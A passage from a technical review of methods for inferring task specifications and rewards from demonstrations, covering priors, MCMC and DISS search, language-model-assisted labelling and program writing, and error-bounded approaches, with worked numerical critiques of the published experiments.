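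Shah and colleagues attribute these extra orderings to the forest prior's preference for long chains, but the published settings imply the opposite preference. With five subtasks, the forest prior generates an average of only 1.3 ordered pairs, compared with 5.2 for the set-of-chains prior. The size-based likelihood may be the cause. A forest can put one subtask before four others, which multiplies the likelihood by 16 per demonstration, even though a random order would put that subtask first one time in five.

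The second test used 71 demonstrations by six people, who set a table while a motion-capture system tracked their wrists and the eight pieces. The true specification was to avoid the centrepiece, place every piece that the meal required, and put down the large plate, small plate and bowl in that order. With the set of chains, the true formula was always among the top five. With the forest prior, the inferred formulas had extra orderings, and even after all 71 demonstrations the most probable formula included "fork before spoon", a rule that only four demonstrations broke.

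Placing the fork first is probably a habit that the method wrongly classified as a requirement. The similarity is still 12/13, or 92%, and a robot that always places the fork first will set the table correctly. But someone who used the formula to judge other people's work would reject four good demonstrations.

The result is also hard to reconcile with the intended penalty for violations. Adding the fork rule to the true specification, which has 12 clauses, gains one doubling in each of the 67 demonstrations that satisfy the rule. In each of the other four, it loses the 12 doublings that the true specification earns and also incurs the penalty. The formula with the fork rule can therefore score higher only if the penalty is less than about five doublings, but a penalty that cancels four satisfactions of a 13-clause formula would be 52 doublings. Using 103 as an ordinary weight instead of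 a logarithm in the program would explain the published result, though the search may also have missed the better formula.

For the third test, Shah and colleagues simulated 24 air-combat exercises, each with 18 friendly aircraft. An expert acting as mission commander labelled each exercise according to whether it had achieved three objectives. The method had to predict the expert's label for exercises it hadn't seen. The F1 scores below combine precision and recall over both outcomes, and a perfect score is 1.

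| Method | Air superiority | Target destroyed | Losses within 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent neural networks | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| Transformer | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Template with set of chains | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.88 |
| Template with forest | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.88 |

The transformer, a neural network of the kind behind current language models, beat the template on two of the three objectives. The template did best on the third, where one of the propositions supplied to it was already the answer: friendly losses had stayed below 25%. Even there, the inferred formula added irrelevant requirements, such as shooting down 75% of the enemy aircraft, because these usually accompanied success.

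When the training data contained only successes, the transformer classified every exercise as a success, so it detected no failures. The template with the set of chains detected 63%, 100% and 63% of the failures for the three objectives. Its F1 scores were 0.44, 0.66 and 0.60, compared with 0.50, 0.50 and 0.47 for the transformer. Detecting failures without having trained on any is an advantage for task inference, where examples of failure may not exist, but 24 exercises are too few to measure it precisely.

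### Priors based on description length

If no template excludes absurd candidates, the prior has to make them improbable. A *description-length prior* does this by making a candidate less probable the more bits it takes to write down. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues use one for automata in *Demonstration Informed Specification Search*. Their encoding records the number of memory states, the accepting states and every transition that changes the state. The transitions take up most of the encoding, so its length grows roughly as *m* log *n* for *m* such transitions and *n* memory states.

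To see how many bits this needs, suppose each transition takes log₂ *n* bits for each of its two memory states and two bits for one of the four colours. We can ignore the few bits for everything else.

| Automaton | Memory states | Transitions | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid red and reach yellow, which ends the task | 3 | 2 | 10 |
| The same with the drying rule | 4 | 6 | 36 |
| The full running example, which continues after yellow | 5 | 11 | 73 |

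If each bit halves the prior, the drying rule starts out about 53 million times less probable than the plain task. The full version is less probable still, by a factor of more than 100 billion. Yet it differs from the four-state version only in what may happen after the first recharge, and a short episode provides little evidence about that. The automata that Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues learned did include the drying rule, and they differed from the true task mainly in what they allowed after a recharge.

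The same prior penalizes "exactly these ten traces", which scored about 115 nats in the earlier example. Each trace has ten moves with four options each, so writing it down takes 20 bits. All ten take 200 bits, or about 139 nats, which is more than the 115 nats the list gains in likelihood. The list is therefore less probable than the specification that accepts everything, which scores zero and takes almost no space to describe.

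Description length depends on the language. A rule to repeat an action five times is a short sentence, but an automaton for it needs extra memory states to count the repetitions. A preference for short descriptions also cannot be used to distinguish a goal from a bias, as Armstrong and Mindermann showed.

Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues allowed all finite automata as candidates, but they narrowed the problem in two other ways that one of the methods they compared needed to work. They removed white tiles from the labelled examples and merged repeated colours into one. An observer therefore could not learn that the demonstrator has to stand on a brown tile for three steps, because three steps on brown look the same as one.

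### With only one or two demonstrations

The prior matters most when there is little data. In the experiment by Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia, six demonstrations favoured the true task over "avoid lava and recharge" by 23 nats, or an average factor of about 46 per demonstration. The next table combines this average with the description lengths of the three-state and four-state automata, ignoring the experiment's step limit. For comparison, it also shows the odds that the template gives to a single constraint that no demonstration has broken.

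| Demonstrations | Odds for an unbroken constraint in the template | Odds for the drying rule under description length |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 to 1 in favour | 53 million to 1 against |
| 1 | 8 to 1 in favour | 1.1 million to 1 against |
| 2 | 16 to 1 in favour | 25,000 to 1 against |
| 6 | 256 to 1 in favour | 180 to 1 in favour |

Under the template, one demonstration that doesn't violate a constraint is enough to accept it. This is reasonable if whoever listed the constraints included only plausible ones, since a prior of 0.8 means expecting four out of five of them to be real. Under the description-length prior, which doesn't include this assumption, accepting a constraint takes much stronger evidence.

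Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues add a candidate's length to its surprise, which is the negative log likelihood of the demonstrations. They multiply the surprise by a weight that adjusts the balance between the two. They set the weight to 1, and a weight of 2 would count every demonstration twice. They found the drying rule from two complete demonstrations with all automata as candidates. In another test, they needed only one unfinished demonstration because they had limited the candidates to automata that required avoiding lava and recharging. Knowing part of the task in advance can therefore make up for having fewer demonstrations, as long as that knowledge is correct.

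### A missing proposition

Neither a better prior nor more demonstrations can make up for a proposition missing from the vocabulary. Suppose the observer has propositions for red, blue and yellow but none for brown. A demonstrator that walks from blue to brown to yellow then produces the same record as one that walks from blue to white to yellow. The first walk succeeds and the second fails, but every formula or automaton over these propositions must accept both or reject both, so the true task isn't among the candidates.

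The posterior doesn't reveal the problem, because the candidates' probabilities still add up to one and a wrong candidate can have a probability close to one. The observer may notice that the detours to brown tiles look strange even under the best candidate, but only if the likelihood takes the available routes into account. With the clause-counting likelihood, the observer would pick a formula that all the demonstrations satisfy.

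Adding every proposition anyone can think of causes the opposite problem. Suppose the vocabulary includes 20 irrelevant constraints, each of which a demonstration satisfies by accident 90% of the time. All of the first five demonstrations will satisfy about 12 of these constraints, and the template will give each of the 12 odds of 128 to 1. Shah and colleagues assume that the right propositions are given, and propose inferring them together with the formula as future work. People would then not have to write the vocabulary by hand, but the candidate class would be larger, so the observer would need either more demonstrations or a stronger prior over the propositions.

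## Searching for probable specifications

An observer with a prior and a likelihood can score any candidate specification, but there are usually too many to score them all, so it needs a way to find probable ones while scoring only a few. At one second each, scoring the 3 × 10¹⁵ ways to fill in a five-state automaton would take about 95 million years, and the true task may need more than five memory states. Scoring is slow because the causal likelihood requires the observer to work out how a demonstrator with the candidate task would plan, and to start again for each new candidate. The observer also can't improve a candidate by small adjustments, as it could with the weights of a reward function.

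### From strict candidates to loose ones

In *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations*, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues reduce computation by ordering candidate specifications by implication. Counting the demonstrations that satisfy a candidate is quick, but calculating its chance success rate takes much longer. If one candidate implies another and both fit the same demonstrations, the stricter one always scores higher, so the observer can skip calculating the chance rate of the looser one.

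Suppose there are five demonstrations. All of them recharge, avoid lava and obey the drying rule, and three stay out of the water. Each candidate in this table implies the one below it:

| Candidate | Demonstrations that satisfy it | Chance rate needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Recharge, and avoid lava and water | 3 | Yes |
| Recharge, avoid lava, and dry off before recharging | 5 | Yes |
| Recharge and avoid lava | 5 | No |
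| Recharge | 5 | No |
| Anything counts as success | 5 | No |

In a single line of candidates like this one, the count can only rise from 0 to 5, so the observer needs at most six chance rates, even if the line contains thousands of candidates. Most sets of candidates branch, because in many pairs neither candidate implies the other. In that case, the search starts from an impossible task, which no trace satisfies, and works towards looser candidates. It calculates a candidate's chance rate only if more demonstrations satisfy that candidate than satisfy any of its immediate stricter neighbours.

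In the experiment with 930 candidates and five demonstrations, the search took about 95 seconds to find the drying rule. It calculated 172 chance rates, about 18% of the number needed to score every candidate, at an average of 0.4 seconds each.

The 95 seconds apparently don't include the time needed to arrange the candidates. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues arranged them with a *SAT solver*, a program that determines whether a logical formula can be true, and 930 candidates form about 864,000 ordered pairs. But the arrangement depends only on the formulas, so the observer can reuse it in other environments. They could also have derived most of the implications from standard logical identities, without a solver.

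More seriously, the shortcut works only for the non-causal score with equal priors. The causal likelihood can favour the looser candidate, and so can a description-length prior if the stricter one takes many more bits to write down. The method also needs a finite list of candidates, so it can't search all automata.

### Sampling formulas at random

*Markov chain Monte Carlo* (MCMC) moves at random from candidate to candidate, in such a way that in the long run it spends time at each one in proportion to its posterior probability. At each step it proposes a new formula *φ*′ in place of the current formula *φ*. Under the *Metropolis–Hastings* rule, it accepts the proposal with probability

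min(1, [P(*X* | *φ*′) P(*φ*′) *q*(*φ* | *φ*′)] / [P(*X* | *φ*) P(*φ*) *q*(*φ*′ | *φ*)])

where *q*(*φ*′ | *φ*) is the probability of proposing *φ*′ from *φ*. If it rejects the proposal, it stays where it is and counts the current formula again. The rule only compares two candidates, so the observer never has to add up the probabilities of all the others.

We can illustrate this with the scores from the experiment with six demonstrations, if we assume equal priors and proposals that are equally likely in both directions. Adding the lava rule to "recharge" lowers the score by 1 nat, so the sampler accepts that change with probability e⁻¹, or 37%. Adding the drying rule next raises the score by 23 nats. A search that accepted only improvements would reject the first change and so could not reach the full task this way. Once the sampler has reached the full task, dropping the lava rule would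 lower the score by 12 nats, so the sampler accepts that proposal only about six times in a million.

The proposals can come from a grammar, a set of rules for building formulas out of smaller parts. *A Concept Learning Approach to Multisensory Object Perception (2014)* describes how to do this. The sampler treats the current candidate as a tree, picks a branching point at random, removes everything below it and grows a replacement using the grammar's rules. In "always, after blue, no yellow until brown", it might replace "brown" with "red". If the grammar's probabilities also serve as the prior, they cancel, and the sampler accepts with probability

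min(1, P(*X* | *φ*′)/P(*X* | *φ*) × *n*/*n*′)

where *n* and *n*′ are the numbers of branching points in the old and new trees.

*Church (2012)* applies the same idea to any program that makes random choices. The sampler changes the result of one choice, updates whatever depends on it, and accepts or rejects the new version. This suits the template priors that Shah and colleagues used, since these are short random programs. The team ran MCMC in WebPPL, a language for writing such programs. A single step might change whether the fork is required or where a chain of subtasks is cut.

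For each inference, Shah and colleagues drew 10,000 samples and used 100 as a warm-up, since early samples still depend on the starting point. In their first two waypoint scenarios, inference took an average of 10 minutes with five demonstrations and 90 minutes with 50. They compared their method with TempLogIn, which tries all formulas of one length before trying longer ones. TempLogIn took 33 minutes to find formulas with three clauses, which captured none of the required behaviour, and it didn't finish within 24 hours when they allowed five or ten clauses.

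Sampling also gives the observer a distribution over formulas instead of a single best one. If a formula makes up 30% of the samples, its estimated posterior probability is 30%. The estimated probability of a clause is the total share of the formulas that contain it. In an example from Shah and colleagues, there is a 70% probability that the task is to place the bowl and never the fork, and a 30% probability that it also requires placing the plate before the bowl. A robot given only the more probable formula might leave out the plate, but with both formulas it could place the plate first and satisfy both.

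These estimates are good only if the sampler has explored the possible formulas widely enough. For the table with eight pieces, 10,000 samples can cover at most one in 20,000 of the template's combinations. If two good formulas differ in several clauses and all the formulas between them are improbable, the sampler may never get from one to the other.

Drawing 10,000 samples is practical here because counting clauses requires no planning. The causal likelihood takes two seconds per formula, so scoring 10,000 different formulas would take more than five hours. Sampling automata is harder still, because a random change to one transition usually spoils a good candidate. The sampler proposes such changes without using the demonstrations, which often show what is wrong with the current candidate.

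### Searching from surprising choices

*Demonstration Informed Specification Search* (DISS) uses this information. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues turn the problem into a series of easier ones, in which the observer fits an automaton to labelled examples. The demonstrations carry no labels, so the observer has to guess them by repeating three steps:

1. Find a small automaton that fits the labels guessed so far.
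2. Work out how a demonstrator with that task would behave, and find where the real demonstrator's choices are surprising.
3. Take a path that the demonstrator could have followed from there but didn't, and reverse the label that the automaton gives it.

Let *Q* be the value of the action that the demonstrator took, and *V* the combined value of all the actions it passed up. The surprise of that choice is then ln(1 + exp(*V* − *Q*)), and its derivative with respect to *V* is

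exp(*V*)/(exp(*Q*) + exp(*V*))

Making the other actions less valuable reduces the surprise of the demonstrated action, and it does so fastest where the model gave the highest probability to the demonstrator doing something else.

The value of what could come later also matters. For every point *k* at which a path can branch off from the demonstrations, the derivative of the total surprise is

Σ [*p*(*k* before the choice) − *p*(*k* after the choice)]

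where the sum runs over the demonstrator's choices and *p* is the modelled probability of following the demonstrations as far as *k* and leaving them there. If *k* lies beyond a choice, making that choice raises the probability of reaching *k*, so the term is negative. Improving the outcomes at *k* then makes the earlier choice look more sensible.

If the derivative is positive, the observer takes a path that branches off at *k* and succeeds under the current automaton, and guesses that it should be labeled a failure. If the derivative is negative, the observer takes a failing path and labels it a success. The observer is much more likely to pick branching points with large derivatives. In the experiments, a point whose derivative was 0.01 larger was about 150 times as likely to be picked.

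In the drying example, suppose the current automaton represents "avoid lava and recharge". The detour to the brown tile after the slip is then surprising. With invented values of 9.5 for the direct route to yellow and 8.5 for the detour, the detour has a probability of 27% under the model, and the derivative is 0.73. The observer therefore samples the direct route, which succeeds under the current automaton, and adds its colour sequence, "blue, yellow", as a new example of failure.

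An automaton that bans water would fit this label too. But under that task the demonstrator has already failed when it slips, so the model predicts random moves from then on, which doesn't account for the walk to the brown tile. The derivative at the end of the record is now negative. The observer samples a continuation that reaches yellow and labels the resulting sequence, "blue, brown, yellow", a success. To fit both labels, an automaton has to treat yellow differently after blue and after brown, and the drying rule is one of the simplest ways to do so. If the value of the direct route falls to 5 under the new task, the detour has a probability of 97%.

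Some guesses will be wrong, so DISS uses *simulated annealing*, a search that sometimes accepts a worse candidate but becomes less likely to do so over time. It tries to minimise an automaton's *energy*, the sum of description length and surprise from the previous section. A SAT solver lists the 20 smallest automata that fit the current labels, and DISS draws one of them, favouring the smallest. It always accepts an automaton with lower energy, and accepts one whose energy is higher by *d* with probability exp(−*d*/*T*), where the temperature *T* starts near 100 and falls by 1 at each iteration. It accepts an energy increase of 20 about 82% of the time at the start, but only 16% after 90 iterations. Every ten iterations, it returns to one of the best sets of labels found so far. If two labels conflict, the newer one replaces the older one.

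(The printed formula for choosing branching points has a minus sign that would favour small derivatives, and the pseudocode reverses the test for accepting a worse candidate. Both conflict with the explanation in the text, which the account here follows.)

### How well DISS searched

Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues compared DISS with two simpler searches on the two tests described earlier. One tried automata in order of size and could skip those that reject any of the demonstrations. The other was DISS with branching points chosen at random, though it still used the sign of the derivative to decide which label to guess.

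| Test | DISS | Random branching points | Order of size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two complete demonstrations, any automaton allowed | 542 s | 764 s | 617 s |
| One unfinished demonstration, lava and recharging rules known | 353 s | 464 s | 820 s |

DISS found lower-energy automata than either alternative did, and in fewer iterations. With the two rules known, it found a probable automaton in fewer than six iterations. With any automaton allowed, the energy fell sharply at about 15 iterations, when DISS inferred that touching lava leads to permanent failure. This is impressive because the solver is biased toward small automata and needs quite a few negative examples before it includes a permanent failure state.

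Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues acknowledge that the running times exaggerate the advantage of DISS. DISS often returned to automata it had already planned for, while the other searches tried more new ones and had to plan for each. The number of iterations is the fairer comparison, and DISS did better on that too. However, both tests used the same small gridworld and hidden task.

Some of the learned automata were wrong about what is allowed after a recharge but had exactly the same energy as the best one found. A better search couldn't have chosen between them, so the search did not cause all of these errors.

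The method can also go wrong when two actions have the same effect. If the environment has two versions of "left" and the demonstrator uses one, the other looks like a route the demonstrator rejected. DISS may then label that route a failure, even though it has the same effect as the one the demonstrator took. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues propose treating all actions as equivalent at first, and distinguishing two only when some candidate specification gives them different values.

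DISS is better suited to finding good candidates than to measuring their probabilities. Annealing biases the search towards low energies, so the number of visits to an automaton doesn't estimate its posterior probability. An observer can compare the automata found by weighting each by exp(−energy), but this gives no weight to any automaton the search missed.

### Asking a language model about traces

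A language model can help with the search if someone can describe part of the task in words. In *L\*LM*, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues first tried asking a model to write the automaton itself, but the results had little to do with the task. They had more success when they asked simple questions, such as whether "red, blue" is a positive example, and let the model answer yes, no or unsure.

These questions fit inside the first step of DISS. The solver finds two small automata that agree with all the labels so far, and the observer asks about a sequence that one accepts and the other rejects. A yes or no becomes a new label, while the observer ignores "unsure" and asks something else. Allowing "unsure" as an answer improved the results. Without it, the model often wrote in its reasoning that it was unsure and then made up an answer.

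The experiment used two demonstrations and Mixtral-8x7B, which is much weaker than current models. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues allowed between 0 and 32 questions per iteration, and more questions generally led to lower energies. Many runs found exactly the right automaton. With no questions, the method is just DISS, and those runs never found an automaton as probable as the true one within the iteration limit, so DISS alone may be less reliable than it appeared in its own experiments.

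The demonstrations were still necessary. Even when the prompt contained all three rules, the search needed 5 to 15 iterations to find a good automaton. Leaving out the drying rule made little difference, because labels guessed from the demonstrations compensated for it. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues also tried L\*, a classic algorithm that builds an automaton by asking about its individual transitions. It did no better than comparing two automata, and often did worse. Many of its questions did little to identify the right candidate, but a wrong answer could still make the automaton unnecessarily large.

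### Letting a language model write the candidates

*Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (Jha, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives the language model a larger role. Its method, ROTE, prompts the model with a record of someone's behaviour to write Python programs that would behave the same way. ROTE generates 30 programs and reweights them by Bayes' rule. Each program predicts one action at every step, which gets a probability of 1 − *ε*, and the other actions share *ε* equally.

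Suppose *ε* is 0.1 and there are six possible actions. An observed action then has a probability of 0.9 if the program predicted it and 0.02 if it didn't, a ratio of 45. The likelihood of a program that predicts 18 of 20 actions is therefore 45², or about 2,000, times that of one that predicts 16. The prior is the probability that the language model assigned to the program's text. But the model had already seen the behaviour when it wrote the program, so the same evidence counts twice and the posterior is too confident.

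Jha and colleagues tested ROTE on a gridworld with coloured blocks and on Partnr, a household simulator. They compared it with asking a language model directly for the next action and with AutoToM, which infers the agent's goals and beliefs. The table gives each method's best result across three small language models.

| What the method had to predict | ROTE | Language model alone | AutoToM | Random guessing |
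|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted agents, several steps ahead | 52% | 34% | 20% | 17% |
| People, several steps ahead | 33% | 18% | 16% | 17% |
| Household agents' next tool | 54% | 33% | 5% | 5% |

ROTE was clearly the best of the three, but AutoToM did hardly better than guessing in any of these tests, and the language model alone did no better than guessing when predicting people's actions. ROTE predicted a person's next action about as accurately as other people did. It was more accurate than they were on some repetitive patterns, but less accurate on tasks with a goal, such as moving all the pink blocks to a corner.

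A program of this kind describes what an agent does, which isn't the same as the agent's task. If a demonstrator always takes the longer route because it wrongly thinks a door is locked, the best program will predict the longer route without identifying it as a mistake. To infer a specification, the language model would instead have to write rules for success, and the observer would need a planner to work out the behaviour that each rule implies.

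Chan and Cotterell (2026), in *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors*, correct for the double counting. They infer a program from examples of its inputs and outputs, which is an easier problem because every example is labelled. Each program *f* gets the weight

P₀(*f*) × [1 if *f* fits every example, otherwise 0] / *q*(*f*)

where P₀ is the language model's probability for the program before it sees the answers to any further questions, and *q* is its probability under the prompt that produced the program. Dividing by *q* compensates for the fact that the language model writes some programs more often than others.

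They tested this on CodeARC, a benchmark of 1,114 Python functions, and chose each new input to be as informative as possible. With ten initial examples, the language model Qwen2.5-32B reached 41.5% accuracy, compared with 29.9% when it chose its own inputs and decided when to stop. Accuracy fell from 26.4% to 22.6% for Ministral-8B but rose for the other four models, by up to 22 percentage points.

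### When the right candidate never comes up

Reweighting by Bayes' rule only divides probability among the programs that have already been proposed, and the weights add up to one even if all of those programs are wrong. If a language model writes the right program 1% of the time, 30 independent attempts will all miss it with probability 0.99³⁰, or 74%. With 300 attempts, the probability falls to 5%, but more attempts don't help if the model has no chance of writing the right program.

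Chan and Cotterell's estimates converge on the true posterior as samples are added, provided that the language model gives some probability to every program that the posterior does. With limited samples, the right program may be missing, or a wrong one may gain more than half the weight first, which ends the search. This happened often because the language models were overconfident. The program that each of the six models initially rated most probable was right much less often than its probability implied.

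The posterior can recover only if the observer keeps proposing new candidates. Chan and Cotterell do this when the *effective sample size* becomes too small:

(Σ *w*)² / Σ *w*²

The effective sample size is 30 for 30 programs with equal weights *w*, and close to 1 if one program has nearly all the weight. The language model then writes a new set of programs with all the answers so far in its prompt. However, 20 copies of the same wrong program also have an effective sample size of 20, so this measure can't detect that they are wrong. The error becomes apparent when an example contradicts the program and reduces the weight of every copy to zero.

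Demonstrations rarely contradict a candidate specification completely, since any action could be an error. ROTE replaces a program only if it predicts none of 20 actions correctly, and it makes at most two attempts at replacement. A program that is right half the time therefore stays on the list, even if a much better one is missing. Replacing programs improved ROTE's early predictions when it started with only a few programs, but made little difference when it started with more.

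DISS doesn't depend on a fixed list of candidates, because its solver can produce any automaton that fits the current labels. *L\*LM* keeps this advantage by using the language model only to label traces, although one wrong label can exclude the true task for that iteration. If a language model writes the candidates instead, the observer could also draw some from a grammar, which would give every formula at least a small chance of being drawn. But if each bit of description halves that chance, the 36-bit automaton for the drying rule would be drawn only once in about 70 billion tries, so the demonstrations would still have to guide the search.

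## Methods that bound the errors instead of giving them probabilities

To compute a likelihood, an observer needs to know how often each kind of mistake happens, and usually has to guess. The observer may have a better idea of how large the mistakes can be. For example, they might know that a sensor misreads at most one colour per walk, or that a trainee's routes are never more than 25% longer than necessary. Several methods use such a bound to discard every candidate task that would require a larger error, and treat the rest as possible.

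### Faulty recordings

Fahim, Lagoa and Meira-Góes (2026), in *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty*, apply this idea to traces that a faulty sensor has corrupted. A recorded trace lists which propositions are true at each step. They assume at most *k* of these truth values are wrong and consider every trace that differs from the recorded one in at most *k* values.

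In their two-step example, there are two propositions, *a* and *b*. The record has only *a* true at step 1 and only *b* true at step 2. It contains four truth values, so with *k* = 1 there are five possible traces:

| Sensor error | True at step 1 | True at step 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | *a* | *b* |
| Wrongly reported *a* at step 1 | Neither | *b* |
| Missed *b* at step 1 | *a* and *b* | *b* |
| Missed *a* at step 2 | *a* | *a* and *b* |
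| Wrongly reported *b* at step 2 | *a* | Neither |

The method needs each attempt to be labeled as a success or a failure. The formula has to accept at least one of the five traces if the attempt succeeded, and reject at least one if it failed. A solver then looks for the shortest formula that meets this requirement for every recorded trace, or for all but a chosen share of them.

One labelled success tells the observer very little under this rule. "Always *a*" fits if the sensor missed *a* at step 2, and "never *a*" fits if it wrongly reported *a* at step 1. "Always both *a* and *b*" would take two errors, so the solver rejects it. The method also needs labelled failures, because a formula that accepts everything fits any number of successes. (The maximum entropy likelihood avoids this problem by giving a low score to tasks that random actions often satisfy.)

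The method can handle the sensor that missed a brown tile, since one of the possible traces has the brown tile restored. But the number of possible traces grows quickly with the number of errors allowed. A ten-step record with four colours contains 40 truth values, so there are 41 possible traces if at most one value is wrong, 821 if at most two are, and 10,701 if at most three are.

All of these traces count equally. If we knew that the sensor gets each truth value wrong 1% of the time, the record would be 99 times more probable if it had no errors than if it had any particular single error. A likelihood therefore makes better use of the data when the error rate has been measured. A bound makes more sense when we know the worst the sensor can do but not how often it makes errors.

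Fahim and colleagues compared their method with Flie, an existing solver that tolerates wrong labels but assumes that the traces are correct. They modified a version of Flie so that a user could require certain propositions to appear in the formula, as their own method allows. In each of ten tests, they generated traces from a known formula and corrupted some of the traces. No method recovered a true formula exactly. The new method and the modified Flie returned the same formula in four tests. The new method was slower in nine tests, taking up to 73 seconds where the modified Flie took less than one.

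Four of the tests used the rule that whenever a room is hot and occupied, the air conditioning is on at the next step. In three of them, the new method learned that whenever the air conditioning is on, the room is occupied, which reverses the rule and leaves out the heat. Fahim and colleagues argue that their formulas are generally closer to the true ones, but they had no numerical measure of closeness and call the results preliminary. The idea is sound, but these tests give little reason to prefer the new method to the modified Flie.

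### Declared limits on suboptimality

Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, put a bound on the demonstrator instead of the sensor. (They are not the Kim and colleagues who studied foresight.) They observe several demonstrators, and someone declares a limit *ε*ₖ on how far demonstrator *k* can fall short of the best possible expected reward. They keep every reward function *R* for which

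Reg(*π*ₖ, *R*) ≤ *ε*ₖ for every demonstrator *k*

where Reg is the regret defined earlier and *π*ₖ is the demonstrator's policy. To fix the scale, they require the rewards for all state-action pairs to be non-negative and add up to 1. A linear program can then search the remaining set.

Adding a demonstrator can only shrink the set of possible rewards or leave it unchanged, because each one adds a requirement without removing any. The set shrinks if some reward still in it would give the new demonstrator a regret above that demonstrator's limit. A demonstrator who does something new is especially useful. For example, a reward that gives equal value to everything the earlier demonstrators did, and zero to anything else, makes all of them optimal. A new demonstrator who behaves differently scores lower under this reward, and a tight enough limit on their regret rules it out.

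An invented example shows how demonstrators who are far from optimal can still rule out wrong rewards. Only the middle of three routes earns any reward. Demonstrators A and B each take it half the time. Otherwise, A takes the left route and B takes the right. Both have a true regret of 0.5, which is also their declared limit.

| Reward | Regret of A | Regret of B | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for the middle route | 0.5 | 0.5 | Yes |
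| 1 for the left route | 0.5 | 1 | No |
| 1 for the right route | 1 | 0.5 | No |
| 1/3 for each route | 0 | 0 | Yes |

With A alone, the observer couldn't rule out a reward for the left route. Adding B rules it out, even though B performs no better than A. The general theorem of Kim and colleagues uses the same mechanism. If some demonstrator is already close to its limit under the right reward, and the truly best behaviour beats that demonstrator by even more under a wrong reward, then the wrong reward is ruled out. This is because some other behaviour is better still under the wrong reward, so the demonstrator would exceed its limit.

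A tight guarantee requires at least one demonstrator with a small limit, because a reward under which the best and worst behaviour differ by less than every declared limit can never be ruled out. Larger errors can remain too. In the example, a reward of 0.6 for the left route, 0.3 for the right and 0.1 for the middle stays in the set, although it ranks the best route last. Kim and colleagues say that the guarantee needs no near-optimal demonstrator, but this is true only in the sense that no demonstrator has to behave much like the best policy.

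The set always contains useless rewards, such as the one that gives everything the same value, so Kim and colleagues choose the reward that best separates the average demonstrator from a poor baseline policy. They tested this on a 20 × 20 grid with 20 shortcuts, where each demonstrator knew only one shortcut. Under the chosen reward, the policy that was best for the true reward had an average regret of 0.389 with one demonstrator and 0.043 with all 20. Under the reward from maximum entropy IRL, its regret stayed near 0.55. However, for that comparison they fixed the rationality coefficient at 1 for every demonstrator instead of fitting it to the data.

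They also tested the method on a language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, with five demonstrators who could each use one of five arithmetic tools correctly. The trained model had to score a correct response above one with a mistake. It did so 75% of the time with all five demonstrators, while the maximum entropy version averaged 32%, worse than guessing.

### Two estimators that keep a constant error

Kim and colleagues prove that maximum entropy and ranking estimators can keep a constant error even when the declared limits almost determine the answer. Their example for maximum entropy is a choice between two actions. One demonstrator picks the better action, say, 99% of the time and has a limit of 0.01. The others always pick the worse action and have a limit of 1, which is too loose to rule anything out, so their demonstrations don't affect the feasible set. The set's worst-case error is about 0.01.

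The maximum entropy estimator instead adds up all the demonstrators' log likelihoods, using a rationality coefficient fixed in advance for each limit. If the coefficients are 10 for the good demonstrator and 1 for the bad ones, 27 bad demonstrators are enough to make the worse action look better by at least 0.5, where the largest possible difference is 1.

The ranking estimator learns from comparisons between demonstrators. In the proof, one demonstrator always chooses the best action, and two others choose it about 1% of the time and otherwise take a useless action. There are three comparisons, each ranking one of these demonstrators above a fourth who never chooses the best action. None compares the perfect demonstrator with either of the two poor ones, so the estimator assigns all the reward to their useless action, which appears in two of the three comparisons.

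These proofs are correct, but the estimators lacked some of the information that the feasible set used. For example, the ranking estimator wasn't given the fact that one demonstrator was perfect. A maximum entropy estimator that gave the bad demonstrators a coefficient of zero would ignore them, as the feasible set does. The result is a good reason not to pool demonstrators of very different quality under a carelessly chosen error model, but it doesn't show that every likelihood would fail on the same data.

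### When the declared limit is wrong

A limit that is too loose makes the demonstrations less informative, while one that is too tight excludes the true reward. If we had set a limit of 0.3 for A and B, we would have excluded the reward of 1 for the middle route. We would have had no sign of the mistake, because a reward that gives everything the same value satisfies any limit, so the set is never empty.

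Diluted versions of the true reward remain in the set, which limits the damage. For example, a reward of 0.7 for the middle route and 0.15 for each of the others gives both demonstrators a regret of 0.275 and leads to the same best behaviour as the true reward. But the guarantee no longer holds, and the observer may choose a different reward from the set. If someone declares an imperfect demonstrator optimal, with a limit of zero, even the diluted versions are excluded.

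When the limits are unknown, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose ones and tightening them while monitoring performance on validation data. This requires the observer to have some other way to recognise good performance, and it may not have one.

The method also infers rewards for single states and actions, so it can't express the drying rule unless someone adds the right memory to the state. We could apply the same test to specifications, keeping every candidate for which the demonstrator's chance of success falls short of the best possible by no more than a set limit. But a specification can't be scaled down as a reward can, so too tight a limit would exclude the true task, while a specification that counts anything as success would pass under any limit.

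### Skipped steps and cheaper routes

Two earlier methods infer temporal logic formulas without a likelihood. *Interpretable Apprenticeship Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Kasenberg and Scheutz, 2017) measures how badly a trace violates a formula by counting the fewest steps that must be deleted for the trace to satisfy it, with later steps counting less. A trace with three steps on lava therefore counts as a worse violation than a trace with one, although both fail the specification. Deleting steps can't add a missing visit to yellow, however, so this measure is better suited to prohibitions than to goals.

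They look for short formulas that the demonstrator violates much less than a random agent would. One version of the score uses only the states the demonstrator reached, and the other uses its actions. To compare the two, they used an example where an agent could either try to reach a good state, with a 1% chance of success at each attempt, or not try. The task was to always be in the good state. The demonstrator tried every time and succeeded once in 30 attempts. The search returned an impossible formula in 18 of 20 runs with the state-based score, but found the true formula in all 20 with the action-based score. Two years later, Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia's causal likelihood made similar use of intended moves.

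The second test simulated a cleaning robot with 77 possible states, and the search took about nine hours with the action-based score. It never returned the formula that had generated the behaviour, but it found simpler ones, such as "the room is always clean", that produce the same behaviour. Kasenberg and Scheutz acknowledge that IRL could probably have solved both problems faster.

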